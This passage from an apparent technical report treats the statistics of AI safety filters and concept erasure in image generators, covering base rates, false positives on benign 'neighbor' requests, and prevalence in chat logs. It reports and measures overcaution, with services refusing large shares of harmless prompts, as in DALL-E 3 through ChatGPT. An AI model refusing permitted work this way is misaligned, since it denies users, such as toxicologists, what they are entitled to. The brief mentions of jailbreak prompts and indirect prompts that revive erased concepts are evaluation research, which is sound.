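| 10% | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 333 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 0.01% | 3,333 | 9,999 | 89,991 |

Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a likelihood ratio of 99 requires a false positive rate of about 1% or less, and a ratio of 999 requires about 0.1% or less. As a rule of thumb, if a system's false positive rate is higher than the prevalence, most of its blocks will be mistakes.

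Pollanen proves that it doesn't help to rescale the classifier's scores so that 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm, because rescaling leaves the requests in the same order and every cut-off keeps its likelihood ratio. Raising the cut-off usually does help, but it also causes more misses. On the bell-curve ROC that systems A and B shared in the previous section, a cut-off with a likelihood ratio of 999 stops only about 65% of target requests.

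Prevalence alone doesn't change which of two systems has the higher likelihood ratio. A's is 90 and B's is 9.9, so a larger share of A's blocks are correct at any prevalence. When 1% of requests are harmful, 48% of A's blocks are correct, compared with 9% of B's. When 0.1% are harmful, the figures are 8% and 1%. B can still be the better choice if misses are serious enough.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts a typical detector would require. On a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check twelve an hour, so each shift would need about 37,000 analysts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring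 and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. Its ROC curve looks excellent, but with one attack per 100 harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

The problem is easy to miss on safety test sets because they contain a far higher share of harmful requests than any ordinary service would receive. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a guardrail on 720 harmful and 250 benign prompts, so 74% of the set is harmful. Its two main measures, the answer rate on harmful prompts and the refusal rate on benign ones, don't depend on that share. But it also uses macro-F1 in choosing thresholds. This score averages how well the system identifies each of the two classes, and it does depend on the share of harmful prompts. The 95%/5% system would score 0.94 on a set with those proportions and 0.62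 on traffic with 1% prevalence. A threshold that maximizes macro-F1 on the test set may therefore be a poor one for the traffic.

### The mix of benign requests

So far we have assumed that every benign request is equally likely to be blocked. In practice, a harmless question about lethal doses is much more likely to be blocked than a request for a pancake recipe.

Suppose that benign neighbors make up 1% of benign traffic and the system refuses 40% of them, while it refuses 0.05% of other benign requests. The overall false positive rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each group is:

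$$F = 0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.0005 = 0.0045$$

The overall false refusal rate is 0.45%, but 89% of the false refusals fall on neighbors, the harmless requests close to the removed concept. Someone whose job consists of asking such questions would be refused two times in five.

In the next table, the system stays the same and only the share of neighbors among benign requests changes. The last column assumes 95% sensitivity and 1% prevalence.

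| Neighbors among benign requests | Overall false positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45% | 68% |
| 3% | 1.2% | 43% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 11% |
| 100% | 40% | 2.3% |

The top row might represent a general chatbot and the third a service for toxicologists. The bottom row is a benchmark made entirely of neighbors. A developer could truthfully report that this system refuses 0.45% of harmless requests, and a critic 40%.

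The table also affects the results for the three settings above, which used a 5% false positive rate. If a developer measured that rate on a test set rich in neighbors, the rate on traffic would be much lower, and a smaller share of blocks would be mistakes. With $F$ at 0.45%, positive predictive value at 0.1% prevalence is 17% instead of 1.9%. In this case, moving from the test set to traffic lowers positive predictive value by reducing prevalence but raises it by reducing the share of neighbors.

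Real detectors vary in this way too. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests HERALD, a detector that reads a language model's internal activity, on seven sets of benign prompts. When used with one version of Llama, HERALD wrongly flagged none of the prompts in three sets, including one of programming tasks and one of school mathematics, but 5.3% of those in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The average over the seven sets was 1.2%. This average weights each set equally, so it describes a service whose benign traffic contains equal shares of prompts like those in each set. The false positive rate could be close to zero for a coding assistant and several times the average for a general chatbot.

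Results can also differ between groups of people who are equally unlikely to mean harm. Pollanen models two groups with the same rate of violent offending, one of which the police watch more closely. Peaceful members of the closely watched group collect more of the recorded "risk factors" counted by a risk assessment tool, so more of them cross its threshold. In one illustration, the positive predictive value for this group is one-sixth of the other group's. Nurses and toxicologists face a similar problem with a removal system, because their harmless requests contain more of the features the system looks for.

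An evaluator can deal with much of this by reporting a false positive rate for each kind of benign request instead of a single average. A developer who knows the mix of requests on a particular service can then weight these rates with the formula above. However, someone has to sort the traffic into kinds, and the system may handle neighbors worst when they belong to a kind that nobody thought to list.

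### Why sensitivity and specificity shift

A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity. If a service receives twice as many target requests of the same kinds, the system still stops the same share of them. But places where a condition is common usually have different cases as well as more of them, so sensitivity and specificity can differ there. Medical students usually learn that predictive values change with prevalence while sensitivity and specificity don't. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells them to treat the latter two as stable "for all intents and purposes", and mentions the exceptions in a parenthesis.

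Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain this with a simulation. Many diseases are one end of a scale. For example, a person has diabetes if their fasting blood sugar is at or above a certain level. Measurement error seldom changes the result for people far from that level, but it often puts people close to it on the wrong side. A test's sensitivity therefore depends on what share of sick people are just past the cutoff, and its specificity depends on what share of healthy people are just short of it.

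Shifting the whole population away from the disease lowered prevalence. The remaining sick people were mostly just over the line, so sensitivity dropped, while most healthy people were now far from it, so specificity rose. Between the extremes, sensitivity and specificity each changed by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. In a second simulation, the sick and the healthy formed two separate clusters with few people near the line. At the same 20% prevalence, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation.

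Requests to an AI model also range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and the policy sets a cutoff somewhere on that scale. A test set that combines blatant requests for bomb recipes with questions about gardening has nothing in between, so almost any system will do well on it. In a test set of neighbors and disguised target requests, both groups are close to the cutoff. Real traffic probably includes a great many benign requests far from the cutoff, and its target requests may be blatant or borderline depending on who uses the service.

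Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of his patients with sore throats and coughs have. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from the orthopedic clinic, and found that the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. With those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. Another study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers that chance to 50%. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so having the right $\pi$ doesn't help much if $S$ and $F$ were measured on patients unlike the doctor's own.

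Reviews of published tests have found the pattern outside simulations, though not everywhere. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) found a statistically significant effect of prevalence in eight meta-analyses, 35% of those examined. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, and sensitivity showed no consistent trend. In a larger sample, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Leeflang and colleagues think the mix of patients is a likely cause, in which case prevalence would be a sign of the change rather than its cause.

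Target requests differ at least as much as patients do. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, caught only 46% of the harmful medical queries, while Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each caught more than 98%. The paper attributes the tool's low rate to a lack of disguised medical harm in its training data. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran safety classifiers on 669,280 prompts asking for misinformation, so a perfect classifier would have flagged them all. One classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, while the rate in other languages was often above 30% to 50%. If a service became popular in Nigeria, its classifier's sensitivity could fall even though the classifier hadn't changed, and the developer wouldn't see the drop in an English test set.

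A test set can also be too easy because its harmful and harmless examples come from different places. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and trained and tested a malware detector on the mixture. It caught 96% of the malicious apps. When they repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store, it caught 85%. Prevalence was the same in both experiments, and overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the features the detector relied on most was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. The same problem can arise with safety prompts if the harmful ones come from a collection of jailbreaks and the harmless ones from a homework site.

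### Prevalence in conversation logs

This makes it important to know how common target requests are in real use. Two public collections of conversations from 2023 and 2024 provided early evidence.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for the right to publish the conversations, and collected about a million. Two classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 8.12% and 6.05% of the users' messages. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of the messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers read samples of the messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool had missed many toxic messages.

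These figures are poor estimates of the prevalence of target requests. The moderation tool flagged toxic messages, which aren't necessarily requests for the removed concept, and 88.5% of those it flagged were sexual. If the removed concept is sexual content, prevalence on that service may have been 5% or more. All other flags together cover about 0.7% of messages, and the tool didn't check for weapons recipes or an artist's style. The users were also unusual because they needed no account and had agreed to have their messages published. Some were very persistent, and just 211 users sent one jailbreak prompt for erotic writing a total of 3,903 times.

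Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected a million conversations with 25 models from a free public website between April and August 2023. A moderation tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 of them, or 5.4%. They warn that the true share is probably higher, because they found many harmful conversations the tool had missed. The count also includes conversations in which only the model's reply was flagged. Some clusters of near-identical prompts looked scripted, so a few people may account for many of the conversations.

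Prevalence varied widely between models on the same website. Users' messages were flagged in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, but in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Vicuna-33B produced flagged content in 95% of these flagged conversations, while Llama-2-13B-chat did so in 6% of its own. Plausibly, people with harmful requests chose the models that answered them. If so, prevalence depends partly on the removal system, because such users leave strict systems for lenient ones.

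Zhao and colleagues also applied the moderation tool to users' messages in other collections. It flagged none in Dolly, which company staff wrote; 0.16% in ShareGPT, which contains conversations that users chose to share; and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. With the same tool and unit of counting, the estimate ranges from zero to 6.05% depending on where the messages came from.

More recent figures from OpenAI are much lower and measure different things. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often three kinds of conversation occur on ChatGPT.

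| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Most of these messages aren't target requests, since a person in distress needs a careful answer rather than a block. But the figures show how rare a specific category can be on a general service. They also show how much the rate depends on whether users or messages are counted, since signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per user as per message. Even a rare category can involve many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that with about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000,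 where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that prevalence, about one in 500 of the 95%/5% system's flags would be correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol on ChatGPT would break the harassment policy, and that 0.07% would break the policy on sexual content. These figures count outputs, so they correspond to false negatives and not to all target requests. If every such reply answers a target request, their share of traffic is $\pi(1-S)$, which is only a lower limit for the prevalence $\pi$. For sexual content, a share of 0.07% would mean a prevalence of 1.4% if the model withholds the content in 95% of target requests ($S = 0.95$), and 7% if it does so in 99%.

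In the same document, OpenAI reports a test on conversations it had picked because earlier models handled them badly. In that test, 5.2% of Sol's replies in the sexual category were unsafe, more than 70 times the rate forecast for ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns, both there and in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic.

Prevalence also changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They gave a newer model the openings of conversations people had with an older model, had it write the next reply, and checked whether the rate of each kind of misbehavior matched the rate after release. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during one model's time in service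 than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the system, but users' requests also change, and Williams and colleagues list world events, new tools and the seasons among the reasons.

They also tested whether outsiders could use WildChat in place of private logs. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and forecasts from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. These old public logs are therefore a usable rough guide to misbehavior rates. WildChat may be a worse guide to prevalence on other kinds of service. Even the recent ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from software built on OpenAI's models, where the users and their requests may be quite different.

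Prevalence of several percent seems realistic for a broad category such as sexual content on an anonymous free service, but a few hundredths of a percent or less seems more plausible for a narrow category on a mainstream product. The likelihood ratio needed for most blocks to be correct differs more than a hundredfold between these cases. A removal system's positive predictive value therefore means little without the prevalence used to calculate it.

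### Measuring a rare category

The precision of a prevalence estimate depends mainly on how many target requests the sample contains, not on its total size. An estimate within 20% of the true figure, with 95% confidence, requires about 100 target requests. At the 0.05% that OpenAI reports for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, that takes a random sample of about 200,000 messages. At 0.01% it takes a million, all of which need labels. Finding no target requests in 100,000 messages shows only that prevalence is probably below 0.003%, the threshold Williams and colleagues set for detecting a new kind of misbehavior. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

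Sensitivity is even harder to measure on real traffic. Confirming 99.9% sensitivity takes 3,000 target requests, and at 0.1% prevalence, a random sample would need three million requests to contain that many.

Labelling errors matter much more when the category is rare. Suppose 0.1% of messages are target requests, and the labeller finds all of them but also mislabels 0.5% of the benign messages as target requests. The measured prevalence will be about 0.6%, six times the true figure, unless someone corrects for the labeller's errors. The WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M percentages came from classifiers, so they could be too high because of mislabelled benign messages or too low because of missed target requests.

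The usual way to save labor is *stratified sampling*, which Williams and colleagues suggest for very rare failures. The evaluator samples heavily where target requests are likely and lightly elsewhere, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This works well for checking the messages a system blocks. Out of a million messages at 0.1% prevalence, the 95%/5% system would flag 50,900, including 950 target requests, so a sample of 2,000 flagged messages would contain about 37 target requests.

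Random sampling is a poor way to find the target requests that the system misses. The 949,100 unflagged messages contain only 50 target requests, so a sample of 2,000 would most likely contain none. If it did contain one, that message would be weighted to represent about 475 misses, and the system's estimated sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 67%. A second detector that fails on different requests can narrow the search, but it can't find the requests that both detectors miss.

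## Experiments on models with a concept erased

When a model is prompted for a painting in an erased style, it generates something else instead of refusing, so an evaluator has to check the images. In most experiments, the evaluator erases a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022 with public weights. The evaluator then generates images from prompts for that concept and for other things, and uses a classifier to identify what each image contains. The experiments differ mainly in which other things they test.

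### Neighbors as false positives

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark built around four kinds of concept related to the erased one: objects that look similar (a tiger when the target is a cat), painters with a similar style, members of the same family (a guppy when the target is a goldfish), and the other half of a familiar pair, such as "sun and moon". The benchmark covers more than 100 concepts, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt.

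The experiments covered five methods. Gandikota and colleagues developed ESD. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) recalculates the weights that link words to image content, without training. MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) adds small trained modules to the model. Receler and AdvUnlearn also train the model on prompts designed to bring the concept back.

Amara and colleagues report how often the edited model still draws the erased concept, how often it draws the concept when given a synonym such as "kitten", and how often it correctly draws a neighboring concept. They call the last figure "sensitivity", but in the terms used here it is specificity. The table converts their averages for ten erased objects.

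| Method | Sensitivity, concept named | Sensitivity, synonym | False positive rate, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 13.5% | 9.8% | 15.0% |
| UCE | 58.2% | 31.7% | 17.3% |
| MACE | 84.4% | 62.3% | 33.6% |
| ESD | 75.5% | 49.5% | 34.1% |
| Receler | 91.9% | 80.0% | 34.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 91.3% | 60.9% | 35.7% |

On an ROC plot, the unedited model is near the bottom left corner, almost on the diagonal. UCE is almost directly above it. The other four methods form a column at a false positive rate of about 35%, with ESD at the bottom and Receler at the top. One method *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one. MACE dominates ESD, and Receler dominates AdvUnlearn. This leaves UCE, MACE and Receler as reasonable choices.

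The false positive rates in the column differ by only two points, and each has a margin of error of four to six points, so their left-to-right order means little. The vertical differences are more reliable. Receler stops far more target requests than ESD and does about the same damage. UCE barely harms the neighbors but misses five times as many target requests as Receler.

For painters, the same five methods are much more spread out.

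| Method | Sensitivity, artist named | False positive rate, similar artists | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 27.7% | 31.0% | −0.03 |
| UCE | 78.9% | 39.0% | 0.40 |
| MACE | 79.8% | 50.8% | 0.29 |
| ESD | 84.9% | 59.7% | 0.25 |
| AdvUnlearn | 85.5% | 72.6% | 0.13 |
| Receler | 91.3% | 77.2% | 0.14 |

Each increase in sensitivity here comes with more false positives, so no method is better than another on both measures, but some may not be worth using. Moving from UCE to Receler stops 12 more of every 100 requests for the erased artist and spoils 38 more of every 100 requests for similar artists. If one request in 100 were for the erased artist and the rest were for similar artists, Receler would be the better choice only if a miss were at least about 300 times as bad as a spoiled picture.

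These false positive rates also leave out some of the damage. The classifier checks whether a tiger is present, so a tiger with misplaced legs can pass. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of images of neighbors, each with one image from the unedited model and one from an edited model. People preferred the overall quality of the unedited model's images and found fewer distortions in them, even when the other model had been edited with UCE.

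One way to protect neighboring concepts is to give the method a list of them to keep. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added animals such as the tiger and panther to this list, results for the neighbors improved, but the erased concept gradually returned. This suggests that lengthening the list acts more like changing the threshold than improving the method.

### Requests that describe the concept

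*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests erasure with descriptions as well as names, because people don't always name what they want. The benchmark has 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists, 30 company logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions. One for a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". ChatGPT also chose the five concepts most similar to each target, and Wei et al. compared these with randomly chosen concepts.

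The next table gives their results for objects. CA (Ablating Concepts), which wasn't in EraseBench, trains the model to treat the target as a broader concept, so that the prompt "cat" produces some kind of animal.

| Method | Sensitivity, concept named | Sensitivity, long description | False positive rate, random objects | False positive rate, similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 5.7% | 23.2% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
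| CA | 16.5% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| UCE | 82.6% | 73.8% | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| MACE | 98.6% | 70.5% | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| ESD | 89.7% | 61.7% | 12.2% | 25.4% |

When the prompt names the concept, MACE is the highest point on the plot and dominates ESD, while UCE is lower and further left. When the prompt describes the concept, UCE dominates both. CA stays close to the unedited model in both cases, and it leaves neighboring concepts unharmed mainly because it changes very little. A developer who tested only names would prefer MACE for its sensitivity and wouldn't learn that this advantage disappears when users describe the concept instead.

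It isn't always clear whether a description is a target request. For *EMMA*, four native English speakers read a sample of the descriptions and picked the concept from five options. They identified every object but only 80% of the artists, so some of the "misses" for artists may be prompts that few people would connect with the artist. In a harder case, from *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) erased Van Gogh's style, prompted the model for a painting of a starry night, and got one that looked like his. They count this as a failure of erasure. Someone who reads the prompt as an ordinary request for a night sky would call it a benign neighbor and object only if the model refused to paint stars. A workable compromise is to require a starry night that doesn't look like a Van Gogh, which means checking the subject and the style separately.

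### Broad concepts and their members

The SEE benchmark of Saha and colleagues tests whether erasing a concept also erases narrower versions of it. For example, erasing "car" should also erase "red car". The benchmark covers 79 objects in 11 broader categories. Each object has 64 prompts that combine sizes, colors and materials, such as "small red wooden car".

Saha and colleagues tested six methods, two of which this report has not yet described. RECE also edits the weights by formula, and SPM adds a small module that acts less on prompts far from the target. UCE had a false positive rate of 33% and a true positive rate of 70%. These rates were 42% and 77% for RECE, 45% and 75% for AdvUnlearn, 45% and 71% for MACE, 46% and 67% for ESD, and 47% and 66% for SPM. They were 8% and 7% for the unedited model. RECE did better on both rates than AdvUnlearn and MACE, and UCE did better on both than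 ESD and SPM.

SEE counts false positives on everything outside the erased concept, including forks and handbags when the target is a car. UCE's false positive rate is 33%, compared with 14% for similar objects in EMMA, which uses the same base model and list of objects. One would expect the rate for similar objects to be the higher of the two. SEE's long prompts may partly explain the difference, since a model can get more details wrong in "a small red wooden chair" than in "a chair". Still, Saha and colleagues found that erasure damaged concepts closer to the target more.

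Erasing a broad category worked far worse. After erasing "vehicle" with each of six methods, Saha and colleagues prompted the edited models for cars, buses and other vehicles. The models still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before the edit. In six of the 11 categories, every method left the category recognizable in more than 87% of images. Erasure worked best for kitchen and indoor objects, but these were still recognizable in 57% to 66% of images. A developer who erases "weapon" therefore can't assume that the model no longer produces rifles. Listing the members of a category to erase takes more work. Erasing the 63 variants of an object one after another removed it more thoroughly than erasing them all at once.

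Attributes of an erased object, such as the blue of a couch, can also move to another object in the picture. When the prompt included the erased object and one other, this happened in 35% of the unedited model's images and in 52% to 61% of images after erasure, depending on the method. A test that only checks whether the other object is present counts these images as correct.

### Counting against the unedited model

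Some of the false positives in these tables are pictures that the unedited model couldn't draw either, as with the cassette player in the tests by Gandikota and colleagues. Reporting the unedited model's rates alongside the edited model's helps, but pairing the two models' images is more exact.

A paired comparison gives the original and edited models the same prompt and the same *seed*, the number that determines the random noise an image starts from, so any difference between their images is due to the edit. Suppose an evaluator erases "goldfish", asks each model for 1,000 pictures of guppies, and gets these results.

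| | Edited model draws a guppy | Edited model doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model draws a guppy | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Unedited model doesn't | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The raw false positive rate is 320 out of 1,000, or 32%, but the unedited model also failed in 160 of those cases. The edit caused only the 160 losses in the top row. These should be divided by the 800 guppies the unedited model drew, since only those could be lost, which gives 20%. Comparing only the totals, 680 guppies after the edit and 800 before, gives a loss of 15%, because the 40 guppies the edited model gained offset 40 of those it lost.

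The gains also help show whether the edit did real damage. An edit can change a picture slightly and push a borderline guppy across the classifier's threshold in either direction. If that were all the edit did, losses and gains should be about equal. Here there are 160 losses and 40 gains, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance if the pictures are independent. An evaluator could also make a harmless edit, such as erasing a nonsense word, and count how many guppies are lost.

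The same rule applies to target requests. In EMMA, the unedited model produced a recognizable celebrity from just 7.5% of the long descriptions, so only those descriptions can test erasure.

Saha and colleagues gave both models identical seeds but reported overall rates rather than paired counts, so their results only give a range for the share of good pictures that UCE lost. For objects similar to the target in EMMA, the unedited model succeeds 94.5% of the time and UCE 86.0%, so the share lost must be between 9% and 15%. Paired counts matter most when the unedited model often fails. For similar logos, it succeeds only 39.2% of the time and UCE 33.3%. The share lost could be anything from 15% to 100%, because UCE might succeed only where the unedited model failed.

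Overall rates can even make erasure look beneficial. The unedited model drew randomly chosen celebrities recognizably in 78.7% of EMMA's images, and the model edited with MACE did so in 89.9%. The improvement may be real, but the average can't show whether the edited model got worse at drawing some celebrities while getting better at drawing most.

### Why COCO prompts understate the damage

Many papers measure damage by generating images from thousands of captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They report the average CLIP score, which measures how well each image matches its caption, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the images as a group differ from real photographs.

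These averages hardly distinguish between methods. Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 methods on 18 concepts and scored each method's results on COCO relative to the original model's, with 1 meaning no loss. When the erased concept was an object, ten of the methods scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on text matching.

This happens because few prompts mention a neighbor of the erased concept, as in benign traffic generally. If 1% of captions mention one and the edit ruins half of those pictures, the overall success rate falls by only half a percentage point.

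Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, tested this directly by adding neighbors that share a shape or setting with the target. For "gun" they used phones, cameras and umbrellas. The next table compares six methods. Co-Erasing and their own method, TICoE, learn from pictures of the target as well as words. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) weakens the model's attention to the target's name.

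| Method | Sensitivity, guns | CLIP score on COCO | False positive rate, phones | False positive rate, cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | | | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| UCE | 92% | 0.312 | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| SPM | 78% | 0.310 | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| FMN | 74% | 0.310 | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| ESD | 98% | 0.302 | 20.4% | 31.8% |
| Co-Erasing | 100% | 0.304 | 46.9% | 60.3% |
| TICoE | 100% | 0.304 | 4.1% | 7.9% |

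Co-Erasing and TICoE have the same sensitivity and the same CLIP score on COCO, but Co-Erasing loses 60% of the cameras and TICoE loses 8%. Li and colleagues suggest that methods trained on pictures can pick up features such as shape and pose, and so suppress other objects with the same features. A camera held up to the face may share some of these features with a gun, and a COCO caption about a plate of pasta doesn't test whether the camera is suppressed too.

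TICoE dominates every other method in this table, but its developers chose the neighbors, and "gun" has only three. The comparison is strong evidence that COCO scores miss damage to neighbors, but weaker evidence that TICoE would avoid such damage elsewhere.

### What a good replacement looks like

A model can avoid drawing Elon Musk by drawing another person or something unrelated, such as a tree. Both count as successful removal in the tests above. Fuchi and Takagi argue that the first is better, because erasure should remove the concept while the image still follows the rest of the prompt. Their benchmark, EraseEval, uses a language model to describe the images from the original and edited models, and gives a higher score the more closely the descriptions match. The score is zero if the target still appears in the edited model's image.

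EraseEval then checks whether indirect prompts bring the concept back and whether the model still generates unrelated COCO images well. It multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so a zero on any one of them makes the total zero. One method, SDD, scored 0.94 for objects on the first test but damaged unrelated images so badly that its total was zero. An ordinary average would have hidden that failure. However, the total does not show whether a method misses target requests or spoils benign ones, so a developer who cares more about one of these errors needs the separate scores.

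Fuchi and Takagi also found that some concepts are much easier to erase than others. Nearly every method removed the tench (a fish), the gas pump and the golf ball when the prompt named them, but many had trouble with cats, dogs and frogs. The easy objects come from Imagenette, a small image collection that erasure papers often use, so high sensitivity on Imagenette is weak evidence of how well a method will do on harder concepts.

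### Sexual and violent content

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 erasure methods and variants on nudity, violence and horror, using 5,637 prompts from four collections. Stable Diffusion made 8,015 images from these prompts before any concept was erased, and three annotators labelled 42% of them unsafe.

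The wording of a prompt did not reliably predict whether the image would be unsafe. In one collection of prompts from the message board 4chan, all the prompts were highly offensive, but only 23% of the images were unsafe. Many of the prompts expressed opinions and described little that the model could draw. If an evaluator counted every offensive prompt as a target request, most of the "successes" on that collection would come from prompts that produce safe images even without erasure.

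Chen and colleagues avoid this by measuring the percentage fall in the number of unsafe images compared with the unedited model. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers the model during generation, removed 92% at its highest setting. AdvUnlearn removed 71%, MACE 34% and UCE 26%. SPM and both variants of ESD removed less than 8%. On the 4chan prompts, one variant of ESD produced 5% more unsafe images than the original model. The original model produced about 350, so the difference could be chance.

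SLD was the only method tested at three strengths, so it comes closest to having a curve.

| SLD setting | Unsafe images removed | CLIP score on COCO | Extra removal of genital regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.4% | 25.5 | 12.0 points |
| Strong | 80.2% | 24.7 | 6.0 points |
| Maximum | 91.8% | 23.8 | 3.8 points |

These CLIP scores are on a scale 100 times larger than Li and colleagues'. The last column compares how much the method suppresses breasts, buttocks and genitals with how much it suppresses exposed feet, armpits and bellies. At the maximum setting it removes the harmless parts almost as thoroughly as the others, so the higher sensitivity comes with less precision. SalUn, a method that uses unsafe images to find the weights to change, suppressed the harmless parts more than the genital ones. Chen and colleagues think it associated nudity with the whole body.

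These figures don't include a false positive rate on neighboring concepts, so the 13 methods can't be placed on an ROC plot. Measuring that rate would require prompts for subjects such as swimmers, breastfeeding mothers and classical sculpture, along with the unedited model's success rate on each. Doctors and art teachers are among the people most likely to need such pictures, and an average over COCO is a poor measure of how the edit affects them.

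### One setting per method

The benchmarks sometimes give conflicting results for the same method. In EraseBench, UCE preserves similar artists better than MACE, with 61% of images correct compared with 49%. In EMMA, MACE does better, with 58% compared with 30% for UCE. The unedited model scored 69% in both, so the two sets of artists seem about equally hard to draw.

The evaluators used different artists and classifiers, and they also set up the methods differently. Some methods need a replacement for the erased concept. Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt, whereas Wei and colleagues replaced each artist with "art style" for UCE and "style" for MACE. This choice could plausibly change a method's position on the plot by a large amount.

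Results for unsafe content vary in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that ESD removed almost nothing, but in EMMA, when the prompt named the unsafe concept, ESD raised the share of images without it from 47% to 81%. Chen and colleagues used each method to erase 14 keywords at once, including "fight", "blood" and "distorted face", while Wei and colleagues erased one category at a time. Chen and colleagues suspect that ESD needs its settings adjusted for each concept.

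Apart from SLD, each method in these tables was tested at only one setting, so when one method dominates another, the result applies only to the settings the evaluators chose. A gentler version of ESD might have been a good choice. Testing every method at several strengths would require many more images, since SEE already needs more than 20,000 for each edited model.

### Image services that refuse

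Commercial image services also withhold content by refusing prompts, which makes false positives easier to see. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests these refusals with 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game *Minecraft*. It also includes 1,785 harmful prompts. The prompts cover nine categories, including privacy, violence and copyright. Cheng and colleagues made the harmful prompts by rewriting benign ones, so the two groups resemble each other.

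For benign prompts about private individuals, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety checker refused none, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 14.5% and Google's Imagen 3 refused 36%. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% through its API and 88% through ChatGPT. The image model has the same name in both services, so the difference probably comes from other parts of the service. A false positive rate for DALL-E 3 is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which service was tested.

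These rates describe difficult neighboring prompts rather than ordinary requests, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. They also had people check samples of the benign prompts and found that at least 92% in every category were harmless, so a few of the refusals may have been correct.

Across systems and categories, those that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. The correlation would be expected if the systems shared a single ROC curve, but it could also arise if some were on higher curves than others.

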